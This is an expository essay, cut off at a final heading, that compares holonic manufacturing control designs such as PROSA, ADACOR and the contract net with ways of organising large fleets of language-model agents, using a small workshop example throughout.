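# Autonomy and hierarchy in large AI agent fleets: what manufacturing control research teaches

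## Factory control and fleets of language-model agents

Shop-floor control determines which job goes to which machine, and when, during production. From the 1980s onwards, researchers tried to hand these decisions to many cooperating agents instead of one central computer. An agent is a piece of software that observes part of a system and decides for itself within set limits. In a factory, it usually represents a machine, an order or a product and follows fixed rules. Such agents are called machine agents. In 2025 and 2026, companies began to run fleets, which are groups of hundreds or thousands of agents built on large language models and working towards a single goal. Anyone who sets up a fleet has to choose which decisions to leave to individual agents and which to make at a higher level, a problem factory engineers have worked on for some forty years.

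### A day in a small workshop

In a simple example, a workshop has one lathe and two milling machines, A and B. Three orders come in, and each needs two hours on the lathe and then three hours on either mill. The lathe starts at 8:00 and processes the orders in turn. Order 1 goes to mill A at 10:00, order 2 to mill B at 12:00, and order 3 to mill A at 14:00. Order 3 is finished at 17:00, so the makespan, the time from the start of the first job to the end of the last, is nine hours.

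At 11:00 mill A breaks down for the rest of the day, with two hours of work left on order 1. Mill B is idle, so the workers carry order 1 across. At noon a customer rings with a rush order: one hour on the lathe, one hour on a mill, due by 15:00. Engineers call unplanned events like these disturbances. The finishing times shift as follows, if everyone reacts well:

| | Original plan | After the breakdown | After the rush order |
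|---|---|---|---|
| Order 1 | 13:00 | 13:00 | 13:00 |
| Order 2 | 15:00 | 16:00 | 17:00 |
| Order 3 | 17:00 | 19:00 | 20:00 |
| Rush order | – | – | 14:00 |

Anyone standing between the two mills could have dealt with the breakdown, but the rush order is harder. If the lathe puts it first but mill B serves jobs in order of arrival, the rush part reaches the mill at 13:00, behind order 2, which has been waiting since noon. The rush part then comes off the mill at 17:00, two hours late. To avoid this, both machines have to put the rush order first, which makes orders 2 and 3 each finish an hour later. Whether it is worth delaying those orders depends on the customers and their contracts, and a mill's controller has no information about either.

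A real shop has far more jobs, and its plan soon becomes outdated. In *Holonic and multi-agent systems in industry*, Brennan summarised a 2001 workshop where participants pointed out that machine failures and rush orders invalidate the current schedule, and that the scheduling method then under discussion needed minutes to compute a new one.

### From integrated factories to holons

In the 1980s, the favoured approach to factory control was computer-integrated manufacturing (CIM), which aimed to join automated workstations into one fully automated factory. In *Design of Holonic Manufacturing Systems*, Van Brussel and Valckenaers (2017), two Leuven engineers who had studied the problem since 1985, call the results "underwhelming". They explain that the designers of each subsystem had built in assumptions about the larger factory, and these conflicted when someone tried to connect the subsystems.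 Top-down design made matters worse because it forces the important choices at the start, when designers know least about how people will use the system. Later choices then build on the early ones until nobody can undo them. Van Brussel and Valckenaers recommend committing to as little as possible, as late as possible.

In *Rationales for Holonic Manufacturing Control*, Bussmann and McFarlane (1999) argued that a single central controller is practically impossible even for small manufacturing systems because it would be too complex, become a bottleneck, and be too hard to change. They were arguing for a rival approach, and "practically impossible" is a strong claim for a shop with three machines, but their objection is more convincing for larger shops.

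That rival approach took its vocabulary from outside engineering. In *The Ghost in the Machine* (1967), the writer Arthur Koestler used the word holon, from the Greek *holos* (whole) and the suffix "-on", as in "proton", for a unit that is whole in itself and also part of a larger whole. He had in mind living organisms and social organisations, and drew on Herbert Simon's parable of two watchmakers. Both build watches of a thousand parts, and the telephone interrupts each of them about once every hundred steps. One builds each watch in a single run, and an unfinished watch falls apart when put down. The chance of completing a thousand steps without a call is 0.99^1000, or about 4 in 100,000. The other makes stable sub-assemblies of about ten parts and then joins them. The chance of completing ten steps without a call is 0.99^10, or about 90%, and a call undoes at most one small sub-assembly.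 Simon estimated that the first watchmaker would need about four thousand times as long per watch.

Stable intermediate parts let a complex system survive interruption. Koestler added that a holon handles contingencies without seeking instructions from higher levels, but remains subject to their control. A hierarchy of holons is a holarchy.

An engineer named Suda saw that a factory facing tighter demands and faster change would need the same properties, and proposed building one out of holons. In 1992 holonic manufacturing became one of six test cases in a feasibility study for Intelligent Manufacturing Systems, an international research programme, according to Bussmann and McFarlane. Researchers spent a year on five test beds. In 1994 the programme endorsed Holonic Manufacturing Systems as a full project, and more than 30 companies and research groups from Australia, Canada, Europe, Japan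 and the United States took part. The participants defined a holon as an autonomous, cooperative building block of a factory, with a control part, often a physical part such as a machine, and possibly other holons inside it. Brennan describes it in software terms as a special type of agent. Bussmann and McFarlane conceded in 1999 that industry had been slower than academia to take an interest.

### Forms of control

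In 1991 Dilts, Boyd and Whorms sorted factory control systems into four forms: centralised, proper hierarchical, modified hierarchical and heterarchical. The breakdown of mill A shows how these forms differ.

Under centralised control, one computer makes every decision and the machines carry them out. If mill A stops, the computer works out a new plan for the whole shop. Centralised control offers the best chance of an optimal plan because all the information is in one place. But Leitão and Restivo, in *A Layered Approach to Distributed Manufacturing*, note that it responds slowly when there is a lot of information, gets less efficient as the system grows, and copes badly with a failure of the central computer.

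A proper hierarchy spreads decisions over the levels of a pyramid. Each level reports to the one above it and obeys its commands. The two mills have no link with each other, so a report of mill A's failure goes up to a supervisor, which sends a new command to mill B. If the supervisor fails, everything below it waits. Leitão and Restivo describe this form as predictable and efficient, but say that disturbances sharply reduce its performance.

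The modified hierarchy keeps the pyramid but lets units on the same level deal directly with each other. Mill A's controller can arrange for mill B to take order 1, so the supervisor has more time for other work. Leitão and Restivo describe a manufacturing cell in Porto, with two machine tools and a loading robot, whose controller follows this approach.

A heterarchy has no supervisor. The agents are equals and negotiate with each other, so order 1 looks for another mill that will take it. The system copes well with breakdowns, and engineers can add a machine without rewriting the rest of the system. However, no agent has a view of the whole. *A proposed structure for distributed shopfloor control* lists two things that a factory loses when it flattens its control: provably optimal loading patterns and clean central records. The workshop's rush order would be awkward to handle here, because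 no agent has the authority to make order 2 wait.

Holonic control came later, and its designers wanted to combine the predictable performance of a hierarchy with the quick local reactions of a heterarchy. Van Brussel and Valckenaers call the result a "loose" hierarchy. A holon can belong to several hierarchies at once, join one temporarily, and do its own task even when other holons malfunction. The upper level gives advice instead of the commands a classical supervisor would give. In the workshop, a scheduler would recommend putting the rush order first, and mill B's agent would normally follow that advice, but it could still take order 1 at 11:00 without waiting for permission. The weight given to advice varies between designs, and two well-known ones, PROSA and ADACOR, divide authority differently.

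### Language-model agents

A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned to continue text by training on a great deal of it. It becomes an agent when other software lets it call tools, such as a file editor or a web search, feeds the results back as new text, and repeats the cycle until the model reaches its goal or stops without reaching it. Engineers don't write its decision rules in advance, as they do for a machine agent.

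Everything a model takes into account at a given step has to fit into its context window, which holds a limited number of tokens, or fragments of words. Instructions, earlier steps and tool results all use up room, and the quality of the answers can fall as the window fills. This is one of the main reasons to split work between agents. *Building multi-agent systems*, a guide from Claude's developer Anthropic, gives the example of a customer-support agent diagnosing a technical fault. If the agent looks up the customer's order itself, more than 2,000 tokens of order history enter its context and stay there. A second agent can do the lookup instead and return a summary of 50 to 100 tokens.

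The guide gives two further reasons for using several agents. They can search in parallel and cover more ground than one could, and an agent with a narrow job and few tools picks the right tool more often than one with dozens. But in Anthropic's testing, multi-agent systems typically used 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent on an equivalent task, because agents need their own copies of the background, send each other messages, and summarise results at every handover. The company has also seen teams spend months building elaborate multi-agent systems, then find that better instructions to a single agent worked as well. A fleet is therefore justified only when its benefits outweigh the extra tokens and engineering work, and distributed control in factories had to meet a similar test.

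Usually, a planner divides the work and each worker carries out one piece. Anthropic also offers a version called agent teams in its coding tool, Claude Code, where one session leads and assigns tasks to teammates, which each have their own context window and can message one another directly. This resembles what Dilts, Boyd and Whorms called a modified hierarchy. The user can also bypass the lead and talk to any teammate.

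### How large fleets have become

In September 2026 OpenAI set its agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down and had been open for roughly 90 years. The group that solved it had about 10,000 agents running at once. About 88 hours after the first agents started, they had proved that a fluid starting at rest, under a smooth outside force, can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports 2.7 million messages between agents and about 130 billion tokens of output. That averages more than eight messages a second, too many for a human supervisor to read. Company executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

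People made few but large decisions in this run. OpenAI's researchers divided the agents into groups whose members could communicate, and gave some groups the versions of the problem that ask for a proof and others those that ask for a disproof. When nearly 100 agents settled a related question about fluids without viscosity, the researchers moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to gather each group's most useful insights and pass them to the others. OpenAI's account describes no chain of command inside a group, so it is hard to say which of the four forms the 10,000 agents resembled.

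*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a team of 1,000 agents at Anthropic that reproduced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. Anthropic told one lead agent to split the problem and assign the parts, and told the 999 helpers to expect work from it. The agents also had a shared database, where they claimed tasks, left notes and logged finished work. As designed, the team was a two-level hierarchy with a shared noticeboard.

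An earlier Anthropic effort on the same theorem took a researcher and dozens of agents 11 days, and its first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project. The new team used a third as many output tokens. But it also ran on a newer model and started with 47 lemmas that the earlier effort had proved, so the improvement wasn't due to better organisation alone. Companies also use fleets to work on software. *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (Lin, 2026) describes how the coding company Cursor does this.

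### How much should each unit decide?

At the 2001 workshop, Paul Rogers presented a scheduling system for electronics plants, with agents for single machines, production lines and whole areas. The line agents had significant autonomy, but an area agent could force one of them to behave in a particular way to improve the plant's overall performance. Rogers admitted that some people might call this "non-holonic". It would count as holonic under Koestler's definition, in which a holon answers to control from above, but not under Van Brussel and Valckenaers's, in which upper levels only advise. The participants discussed how much autonomy a line agent should have, but Brennan records no agreed answer.

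Builders of fleets now disagree over much the same thing. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when one can treat another as a tool, with a defined request and result, but stumble when they have to deal with each other as lasting peers without a clear hierarchy. But it also reports that making one agent the chief executive of a team building a computer game made little difference. In *The Dot and the Swarm*, Mollick (2026) had expected that people would need to design organisations of agents as carefully as they design companies, but now thinks that AI can learn to organise work too.

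Even if Mollick is right, a model that organises a fleet has to answer the same question as a factory engineer. When a mill stops, or a worker agent finds that the lemma it received is false, how much should that unit decide for itself, and what should it leave to a level above?

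## How holonic systems divide authority between levels

In PROSA (Product-Resource-Order-Staff Architecture), upper levels may advise lower ones but never command them, whereas in ADACOR, machines normally follow a plan from above and gain more freedom to depart from it when something goes wrong. PROSA came first. Van Brussel, Wyns and colleagues presented it in *Reference architecture for holonic manufacturing systems* (1998). It is the most cited design of its kind, according to Derigent, Cardin and Trentesaux in *Industry 4.0* (2020), who counted more than 900 citations by early 2019.

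### What each PROSA holon knows and decides

PROSA is a pattern that engineers use to design the control system of a particular plant. Van Brussel and Valckenaers compare it to the medieval guilds' knowledge of how to build Gothic cathedrals such as Chartres. PROSA has three basic kinds of holon.

A product holon stands for a type of product and holds the recipe: the operations, their allowed sequences, the process settings and the quality requirements. It gives each order a list of permitted next steps and sends the settings to a machine just before work starts. It doesn't decide which machine does the work.

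A resource holon is a machine, vehicle or other scarce resource together with the software that controls it. It holds the resource's current and expected state and an agenda of future jobs. It decides the sequence of those jobs, for instance by priority or grouping similar ones. It also answers what-if queries from orders, such as when a job would finish if it arrived at two o'clock.

An order holon represents one job. It tracks the workpiece, searches for routes through the shop, chooses the one that best meets its objective, and reserves time on the machines. These reservations expire, so the order holon has to keep renewing them.

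This arrangement separates knowledge of how to make a product from knowledge of which machines are free to make it. An engineer can add a product by writing a new recipe, without changing the machines' schedules.

A resource holon's authority is easiest to see when the resource is only floor space. In an experiment at Leuven, two autonomous wheelchairs had to travel in opposite directions between two rooms, through a corridor wide enough for one. Without coordination, both entered at almost the same time and blocked each other. The researchers then gave the corridor its own holon, which assigned time slots. Each wheelchair still chose its own route, but waited outside the corridor until its slot began.

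Holons can contain other holons. Van Brussel and Valckenaers describe a study of networked heat-treatment factories. Each factory appeared to the orders as a single resource offering all its services. An order first chose a factory, then a furnace inside it. The network had no common command centre, and its members had to cooperate without revealing sensitive information to one another.

### One order, with and without a breakdown

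Suppose the workshop with one lathe and two mills runs on PROSA, and orders 1 and 2 have already made their reservations. Order 3's holon requests the processing steps from the product holon, which replies that the job needs turning, then milling on either mill. The lathe's holon offers 12:00 to 14:00. Mill A could then finish the job at 17:00. Mill B is reserved for order 2 until 15:00, so it could finish order 3 at 18:00. Order 3's holon chooses the earlier finish and reserves the lathe and mill A. At noon the lathe's holon starts the job with settings from the product holon, and later reports the result to the order holon. The order holon passes the result to the product holon, which replies that milling may begin.

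Now mill A breaks down at 11:00, with two hours of work left on order 1. Mill A's holon has to mirror the state of the real machine, so it stops offering time for the rest of the day. Order 3's holon repeats its search at regular intervals even after making a reservation, and its next search leads it to mill B. Its old reservation on mill A expires.

Order 1 also needs mill B, which is idle but reserved for order 2 from noon. The outcome depends on how mill B's holon sequences its jobs. If it takes whatever part is waiting, order 1 starts at once, and the three orders finish at 13:00, 16:00 and 19:00. If it keeps existing reservations, the one-hour gap before noon is too short for order 1, which waits until 15:00. The orders then finish at 17:00, 15:00 and 20:00. In either case the holons recover without anyone's approval, but none of them has compared the two outcomes for the shop as a whole.

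### Why staff holons advise

A staff holon, an optional fourth kind of holon, can make that comparison. Its advice may come from a central scheduling program, an artificial-intelligence method or a person. Order holons try to carry out their part of the staff holon's schedule, and depart from it only if they find a significantly better solution or the schedule has become infeasible.

Van Brussel and Valckenaers give staff holons no power of command because they want the benefits of central planning without the rigidity of a hierarchy. When mill A stops, order 1 can no longer follow the morning's schedule, but its holon can look for another mill immediately. Under strict command, the holon would have to wait for a new schedule. A shop can also keep running if its staff holon fails, though probably less well.

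The first PROSA systems ran without such advice. They were heterarchies, and Van Brussel and Valckenaers describe them as myopic, with orders moving through the plant "much like automobiles on the road". Each order picked a sensible route for itself, with no coordination across the shop. The Leuven group later added swarms of small software agents that explore routes and announce each order's plans, which gives the machines a forecast of their load.

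Relying on advice also has a drawback. A staff holon may recommend that order 2 make way for a rush order, but it can't guarantee this, because order 2's holon pursues its own objective and judges for itself whether an alternative is significantly better.

### ADACOR: following the plan until it fails

Leitão and Restivo (2006), in *ADACOR*, wanted control to be "as decentralised as possible and as centralised as necessary". Their design has counterparts to PROSA's product, order and resource holons under slightly different names, but this section uses the PROSA names for both. The fourth kind, the supervisor holon, has a larger role than PROSA's staff holon. It forms and coordinates a group of resource holons, keeps a list of their skills, and offers their combined services to the rest of the factory. It also draws up an optimised schedule for the group, both at regular intervals and after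 a disturbance. A manufacturing cell with its own supervisor can appear to the level above as one resource.

*An Agile and Adaptive Holonic Architecture for Manufacturing Control* (Leitão, 2004) describes how a shop handles a new order in the stationary state, its normal condition. The order holon announces its work to the supervisor, which works out a schedule and proposes a job to a machine's holon. If the machine holon refuses, the supervisor looks for an alternative. If it accepts, the supervisor proposes the dates to the order holon. The order holon may also refuse, and the machine holon then receives a cancellation. Once both agree, the order and machine holons deal with each other directly to deliver the part and start the work.

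Even in the stationary state, a machine can formally reject its supervisor's proposals. How readily it does so changes after a disturbance and depends on its autonomy factor, a number attached to each resource holon. This number is normally low, which means the holon accepts the supervisor's proposals.

Leitão's version of the factor has only two values, low and high. Two other quantities determine when it changes. One is a disturbance signal, which Leitão calls a pheromone after the scent that ants leave for one another. The other is the reestablishment time, an estimate of how long the shop will need to get over the disturbance. The rules are as follows:

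| Disturbance signal | Autonomy now | Reestablishment time | New autonomy | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | – | High | Choose a way to handle the disturbance |
| High | High | Over | High | Start another period |
| Low | High | Over | Low | Return to the usual structure |
| Either | High | Still running | High | None |
| Low | Low | – | Low | None |

### The same breakdown in ADACOR

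At 11:00 mill A's holon diagnoses the fault and tries to recover by itself. When that fails, the holon raises its autonomy factor to high and sends its supervisor the disturbance signal, whose strength reflects the estimated reestablishment time. The supervisor passes the signal to the other machines in the group and to the level above. The signal weakens with each level of supervisors it crosses. Mill B's holon receives it and raises its own autonomy factor. The shop is now in the transient state, which works much like a heterarchy.

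Mill A's holon also has to decide how much work to give up. Leitão suggests using the record of past failures. If half of them were over within one hour and 90% within four, the holon hands back everything planned for the next four hours, which covers orders 1 and 3. After one hour it checks whether the mill is working again, and if not, it makes a new estimate and hands back more. Meanwhile the two orders arrange new times directly with mill B, through a form of bidding. The supervisor can go on sending proposals, but mill B's holon will probably reject them. If the failure had ruined the part, order 1's holon would have had to request new material and plan every operation again.

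When the reestablishment time ends, each holon checks the signal. If it has faded, the holon lowers its autonomy factor and the supervisor takes over again. The supervisor then revises the schedule to fit the arrangements the machines and orders made in the meantime. A machine that is still out of service keeps its high autonomy factor until it runs again.

Leitão wants the transient state to be as short as possible, because the shop has no overall plan while it lasts. But if its estimated length is too short, the time will run out before the holons have dealt with the disturbance. Leitão and Restivo therefore have the system adjust its estimates as it gathers experience.

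ADACOR differs from PROSA mainly in that the weight of advice varies with circumstances. An order holon in PROSA tests advice the same way in normal operation as after a breakdown, whereas a machine in ADACOR becomes harder to direct when it is notified of a problem, even if the problem is elsewhere and the supervisor's latest proposal is good. This drawback comes from using a simple rule. An autonomy factor with more than two values would let machines change their behaviour gradually, but it would require more complicated rules and slow the response. Leitão and Restivo used only the two-valued version in their prototype.

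### ADACOR2: reorganising without fixed states

ADACOR's successor, ADACOR2, drops the two fixed states. Barbosa, Leitão and colleagues argue in *Structural Self-organized Holonic Multi-Agent Manufacturing Systems* (2013) that the original switch worked well in unpredictable conditions but limited the factory to two forms of organisation that the designers had defined in advance. Their new version is meant to find suitable forms while it runs.

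In behavioural self-organisation, each holon handles small disturbances by selecting the behaviour in its set that suits the situation. Structural self-organisation handles larger disturbances by changing which holons work together. A resource holon can move to another supervisor, serve several at once, or work without one. In some plants, the machine itself could move to another place on the floor.

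For example, suppose the workshop's two mills belong to different cells. When mill A breaks down, its supervisor loses its only milling machine, so it searches the factory for another and finds mill B. The two supervisors negotiate a share of mill B's time that helps the first cell without seriously harming the second, and mill B's holon is then asked to join both groups. In the original ADACOR, the first supervisor would have stepped back after the breakdown instead of organising the response.

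A holonic system can reorganise even when nothing has broken down. Barbosa and colleagues give the example of a factory whose structure shifts gradually as its customers move from product A to product B. A holon may also propose a change because it has found a better arrangement. Each proposal has to pass a check called a nervousness stabiliser, which can block it if changes are coming too often.

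Barbosa and colleagues tested structural self-organisation in a simulation of a production cell with six movable machines. When a batch of orders arrived, each machine's holon worked out a new floor layout, and the system automatically adopted the best one. With this feature on, the makespan fell from 1,147.5 to 1,112 seconds, or about 3%, and the average time per order fell by about 11%. Most of the gain came from shorter transport. The real cell behind the model has a fixed conveyor, so the test is better evidence for the value of a good layout than for how to divide authority. The researchers left combining the two kinds of self-organisation for later work.

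### Who decides when to switch

Some designs change their form of control while running, and Derigent and colleagues compare several of them. In ORCA, a global optimiser directs a layer of local ones until a disturbance makes the schedule impossible to carry out. The local optimisers then make the decisions. ORCA has no mechanism for switching back, so a short stoppage could leave the shop permanently without its central plan.

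A 2015 design by Borangiu and colleagues can switch in both directions between centralised and decentralised control. It is meant to keep the central optimum for as long as possible while still coping with disturbances and changes to batches of orders during production.

POLLUX, the most recent of the group, leaves more of the decision to the upper level. That level observes disturbances and adjusts a set of governance parameters, which widen or narrow what the lower holons may do. Because many combinations of parameters are possible, POLLUX first simulates several, and switches to a new one only if it is expected to perform better than the alternatives.

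ADACOR and POLLUX therefore assign the decision to switch to different levels. In ADACOR, the machine that detects a fault starts the switch, and each of its neighbours applies the rule for itself. This is fast and works even if the supervisor is slow to respond. In POLLUX, the upper level compares the options before choosing one, which should prevent some needless switches but takes time and requires an accurate model of the factory.

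### The case for bounded autonomy, and its weak point

These designs use bounded autonomy to try to take advantage of the information at both levels. While a plan holds, a supervisor has information about more of the system than any machine does, so it makes sense for machines to follow its schedule. Just after a breakdown, the machine and the orders it was serving have the most recent information, and they can act before a new schedule arrives.

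A weak point of holonic control is that someone has to set the limits on each holon's autonomy. Derigent and colleagues define autonomy as a holon's degree of freedom in making decisions, and explain that a designer can fix it in advance or a higher-level holon can adjust it during production. In one of their examples, a supervisor removes a machine that is due for maintenance from the orders' options, and the orders can still choose among the remaining machines. The supervisor itself follows rules that a designer wrote.

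In PROSA, the designer must decide how much better a solution has to be to count as "significantly better", how long a reservation lasts, and what rule ranks the jobs at mill B. In the example above, changing the ranking rule alone moved order 1's finishing time by four hours. In ADACOR, the designer writes the switching rules and decides how far a disturbance signal travels. The supervisors' groups also change according to predefined rules, and Leitão accepts that this works only as well as the rules do.

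Designers also have to choose a switching rule early, which is awkward for a movement that began as a protest against early commitment. The rule is a much smaller commitment than a complete factory design and easier to revise, which is a real improvement. But designers still have to judge in advance which disturbances justify abandoning the plan.

A system that uses learning or simulation still depends on people to define good performance. ADACOR2 can discover new structures, but people have to choose the measure for comparing them and decide how much change the stabiliser will allow. They also have to build the simulation that POLLUX uses to compare switches before making one, and choose the measure it optimises. If that measure is average finishing time, for example, a rush order for an important customer counts no more than any other.

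A bad rule can do harm even when every holon follows it correctly. Suppose mill A had been working again by 11:15, but the orders had already moved to mill B and kept their new times. Compared with waiting for the repair, order 1 would have gained 15 minutes, but order 2 would have lost an hour and order 3 two hours. Derigent and colleagues call this kind of unnecessary switch temporal myopia, and list it with nervousness as one of the two main drawbacks of switching designs. They add that researchers have not really investigated how much a switch harms performance. Without that figure, a designer can only guess how serious a disturbance should be before the machines stop following the plan.

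## How agents allocate work without a central scheduler

Machines that stop following a plan need another way to divide the work. After a breakdown, ADACOR's orders and machines switch to a form of bidding, while PROSA's orders make reservations that expire. The bidding derives from the contract net, a protocol in which one agent announces a task, others bid for it, and the best bidder gets it. The expiring reservations are a form of stigmergy, coordination through traces left in a shared environment, such as the scent trails of ants.

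### Announcement, bid and award

*The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) presents a protocol for networks of computers. In the test problem, sensors and processors spread over a wide area had to map vehicle traffic together. For the duration of a task, the agent that needs it done is the manager and the agent that carries it out is the contractor. A contractor can also split its task and manage the pieces, so a temporary chain of command forms around a large job.

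In the workshop with one lathe and two mills, order 1's agent becomes a manager at 11:00, when mill A breaks down with two hours of work left. The negotiation has four steps:

1. Order 1's agent announces the job. The announcement describes the work briefly, lists the conditions a bidder must meet, names the information a bid should contain, and sets a deadline.
2. Each machine's agent checks whether it is eligible and ranks the job against others on offer. In Smith's version only idle agents bid. Mill B is idle, so its agent offers to finish at 13:00.
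3. Order 1's agent ranks the bids as they come in. It can award the job immediately if a bid is good enough, or wait for the deadline and take the best.
4. Mill B does the work and its agent reports the result. Bids are binding, so the agent can't back out after winning.

Managers and contractors both choose whom to work with. In Smith's test problem, managers needed a variety of sensors spread over their area, while each sensor, acting as a contractor, looked for the nearest manager to avoid communication problems. Each side applied its own criteria, and no central program had to combine them.

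If an announcement attracts no bids, the manager can ask every agent for an immediate reply, such as "busy" or "ineligible". If they are all busy, the manager waits and tries again. If none is eligible, it can relax its conditions.

When a contractor fails, the manager announces the task again and another agent can take it. Smith counted this as a gain in reliability, since no single failure can stop negotiations across the network. But the manager can't distinguish a contractor that has failed silently from a slow one, so it needs a time limit. If the limit is too short, two machines may do the same job.

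### The cost in messages

Suppose a shop has 50 operations to allocate and 12 machines that could do any of them. In a contract net, the manager sends 12 announcements, receives 12 bids and sends one award for each operation. That makes 25 messages per operation and 1,250 in total, compared with 50 direct orders from a central scheduler. If the machines and operations both double, the contract net needs 4,900 messages and the scheduler 100.

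The total depends heavily on the details of the protocol:

| Method | Messages per operation | Messages for 50 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Direct orders | 1 | 50 |
| Contract net with separate announcements | 25 | 1,250 |
| The same, plus a notice to each losing bidder | 36 | 1,800 |
| One broadcast announcement, 12 bids | 14 | 700 |
| One broadcast announcement, 3 eligible bidders | 5 | 250 |

The figure for direct orders understates how many messages the scheduler needs, because it also needs reports from the machines before it can decide anything. Even with one report per operation, it would need only 100 messages.

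Smith included several ways to cut message traffic. A manager that has already identified a suitable contractor can skip the bidding and send it a directed contract. This is like a scheduler's order, except that the contractor can refuse and give a reason. In a busy network, where most task announcements would go unanswered, idle agents can announce their availability instead.

Smith also advised using the protocol for relatively large tasks, so that the effort of distributing them doesn't outweigh the gain. Exchanging twenty-five short messages adds little overhead to a two-hour milling job, but would be too much for a job that takes a second.

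### Deadlines and over-commitment

A manager that sets a short deadline for bids may miss a good machine that is about to become idle, while a long deadline leaves the part waiting. Smith's rule lets a manager accept a satisfactory bid early, which reduces the average wait but gives up the chance of a better bid.

Agents can also offer to do more work than they can finish on time. Suppose that at 11:00, order 1 and a repair job each announce a task that needs two hours of milling. Mill B's agent offers to finish order 1 at 13:00 and, before it gets a reply, makes the same offer to the repair job. It wins both jobs and, under Smith's rules, queues them in the order it received the awards, so the second will finish at 15:00, two hours later than its manager expected.

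Smith considered three remedies for over-commitment. Agents could refuse awards, but every award would then need at least one more message, and one refusal might lead to more refusals. Agents could keep only one bid open at a time, but they would then be idle while waiting for the result. Managers could notify losing bidders, but this would add much more message traffic. Smith chose to accept some over-commitment instead, and called the choice tentative.

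The queue also delays rush orders. Smith wanted to let urgent tasks interrupt others, but found it hard to define a rule for precedence that every agent could apply.

### Prices as bids

Price is one such common measure. Suppose order 2 and the rush order both want mill B at 13:00. An hour's delay would cost order 2 €50, and missing the deadline would cost the rush order €400. If each order's agent bids what the slot is worth to its order, mill B's agent can sell the slot to the rush order without information about customers or contracts. People still have to give the order agents the €50 and €400 figures.

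The result also depends on honest bids. An auction can encourage honesty by charging the winner the second-highest bid, here €50. The rush order can't lower its price by bidding less than €400. If order 2 bid €500 to get ahead, it would pay €400 for an hour worth €50 to it. A bidder might also try to change its bid after seeing the others. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) proposes a message format that prevents this. Each bidder first sends a code computed from its bid, and the auctioneer later checks the bid against the code.

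Machines or agents can also bid for work, with the lowest price winning. *MarketBench* (Fradkin and Krishnan, 2026) uses a simple model to show when this is worthwhile. In one example, a cheap worker costs €1 per attempt and can do 60% of tasks, while an expensive one costs €5 and can do 90%. Each finished task is worth €20, and the two workers' abilities are independent. Always using the expensive worker nets €13 per task on average, and using both at once nets €13.20.

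If each worker can predict whether it can do a given task, an auction yields €16.80. The cheap worker wins every task it can do, the expensive one gets the tasks that only it can do, and nobody pays for an attempt that is bound to fail. The whole advantage comes from information that the workers have about themselves and the manager lacks.

### Leaving traces for others

With stigmergy, agents don't need to negotiate. *Ledger-State Stigmergy* (2026) gives a general description with four parts: an agent, a medium, a trace that the agent leaves in the medium, and a rule that links traces to later actions. The trace can be the work itself, as when a half-built column prompts termites to finish it, or a separate marker such as a scent.

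Engineers at Leuven used markers in the form of PROSA's expiring reservations. Van Brussel and Valckenaers explain that these are modelled on the scent ants leave, which evaporates unless other ants renew it.

Holvoet and Valckenaers (2007), in *Exploiting the Environment for Coordinating Agent Intentions*, call the full design a delegate multi-agent system, because orders and machines delegate part of their work to swarms of small helper agents. These helpers travel through a software model of the factory, so no parts move while they search. There are three kinds:

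- Feasibility agents start from a machine and travel upstream. At each machine they pass, they leave a signpost showing which later operations a part can reach from there.
- Exploring agents scout routes for an order, putting what-if queries about finishing times to each machine on the way.
- Intention agents follow the route that the order has chosen and reserve time on each machine.

The Leuven group originally called all of these "ants", but later had doubts about the name. Holvoet, Weyns and Valckenaers point out in *Patterns of Delegate MAS* that ant-colony algorithms score each path and choose among them partly by chance, which their own agents don't do. The Leuven reservations work more like leases that expire.

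### One order through the Leuven system

For example, a factory might have two drills, two mills and two grinders. Drill 1 feeds only mill 1, while drill 2 can feed either mill. Mill 1 feeds grinder 1, and mill 2 feeds grinder 2. An order arrives at 9:00 and needs an hour on each type of machine. Drill 2 is booked until 10:00 and mill 1 is booked until 13:00. The other machines are free.

The signposts show three possible routes, so the order sends out three exploring agents. Ignoring transport times, they bring back these forecasts:

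| Route | Drilling ends | Milling ends | Grinding ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drill 1, mill 1, grinder 1 | 10:00 | 14:00 | 15:00 |
| Drill 2, mill 1, grinder 1 | 11:00 | 14:00 | 15:00 |
| Drill 2, mill 2, grinder 2 | 11:00 | 12:00 | 13:00 |

The order chooses the third route, and an intention agent reserves an hour on each machine. Each machine's agent adds the reservation to its agenda, so it can forecast its load for the next few hours. It uses this forecast to answer exploring agents from other orders.

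The order keeps exploring and renews its reservations every five minutes; without renewal, they lapse after ten. At 9:20 mill 2 breaks down, with repair expected at 15:00. The intention agent sent at 9:25 reports that the order would now finish at 17:00. Exploring agents report that it could still finish at 15:00 on the routes through mill 1. The order keeps its slot on drill 2 and switches to mill 1 and grinder 1. It doesn't have to cancel its old reservations on mill 2 and grinder 2, because they lapse by 9:35.

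A contract net that auctions one operation at a time would have done worse even without the breakdown. Drill 1 offers the earliest finish for drilling, so it would have won the job at 9:00. The part would then have waited for mill 1 and finished at 15:00, two hours later than on the best route.

Holvoet and Valckenaers criticise contract-net designs as myopic because a bid for one step has to reflect everything that follows from it. They say such designs work well in factories with similar machines and flexible transport, but poorly where routes are limited and machines differ widely. Some researchers tried to solve this by having each machine arrange subcontractors for the remaining steps before bidding. But with 12 candidates for each of five steps, there are 248,832 possible chains.

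Exploring agents can't try that many routes either, so in a large factory they sample them. Some agents follow promising routes, and others look for ways around scarce machines.

The forecasts also need a lot of communication. In the example, each round of renewal takes nine visits by exploring agents and three by an intention agent. At twelve rounds an hour, that is 144 visits an hour for a single order. A contract net would need at most 15 messages to place the same three operations. So many visits are practical in a factory because each one runs only a small amount of code.

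Holvoet and Valckenaers tested their system in a simulation of a factory that makes parts for weaving machines. A tram carries containers between the machines and a warehouse. The real factory sent every order back to the warehouse between operations, because its control system had no up-to-date forecasts of when the next machine would be free. When the simulated orders could skip the warehouse, the tram's load fell by 25% and the number of trips by 30%. Two bottleneck machines were busy 93% and 90% of the time, up from 91% and 89%. Both runs used the Leuven system, so the results show the benefit of direct transfers once forecasts are available. They don't show how the system compares with a contract net.

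### What each mechanism depends on

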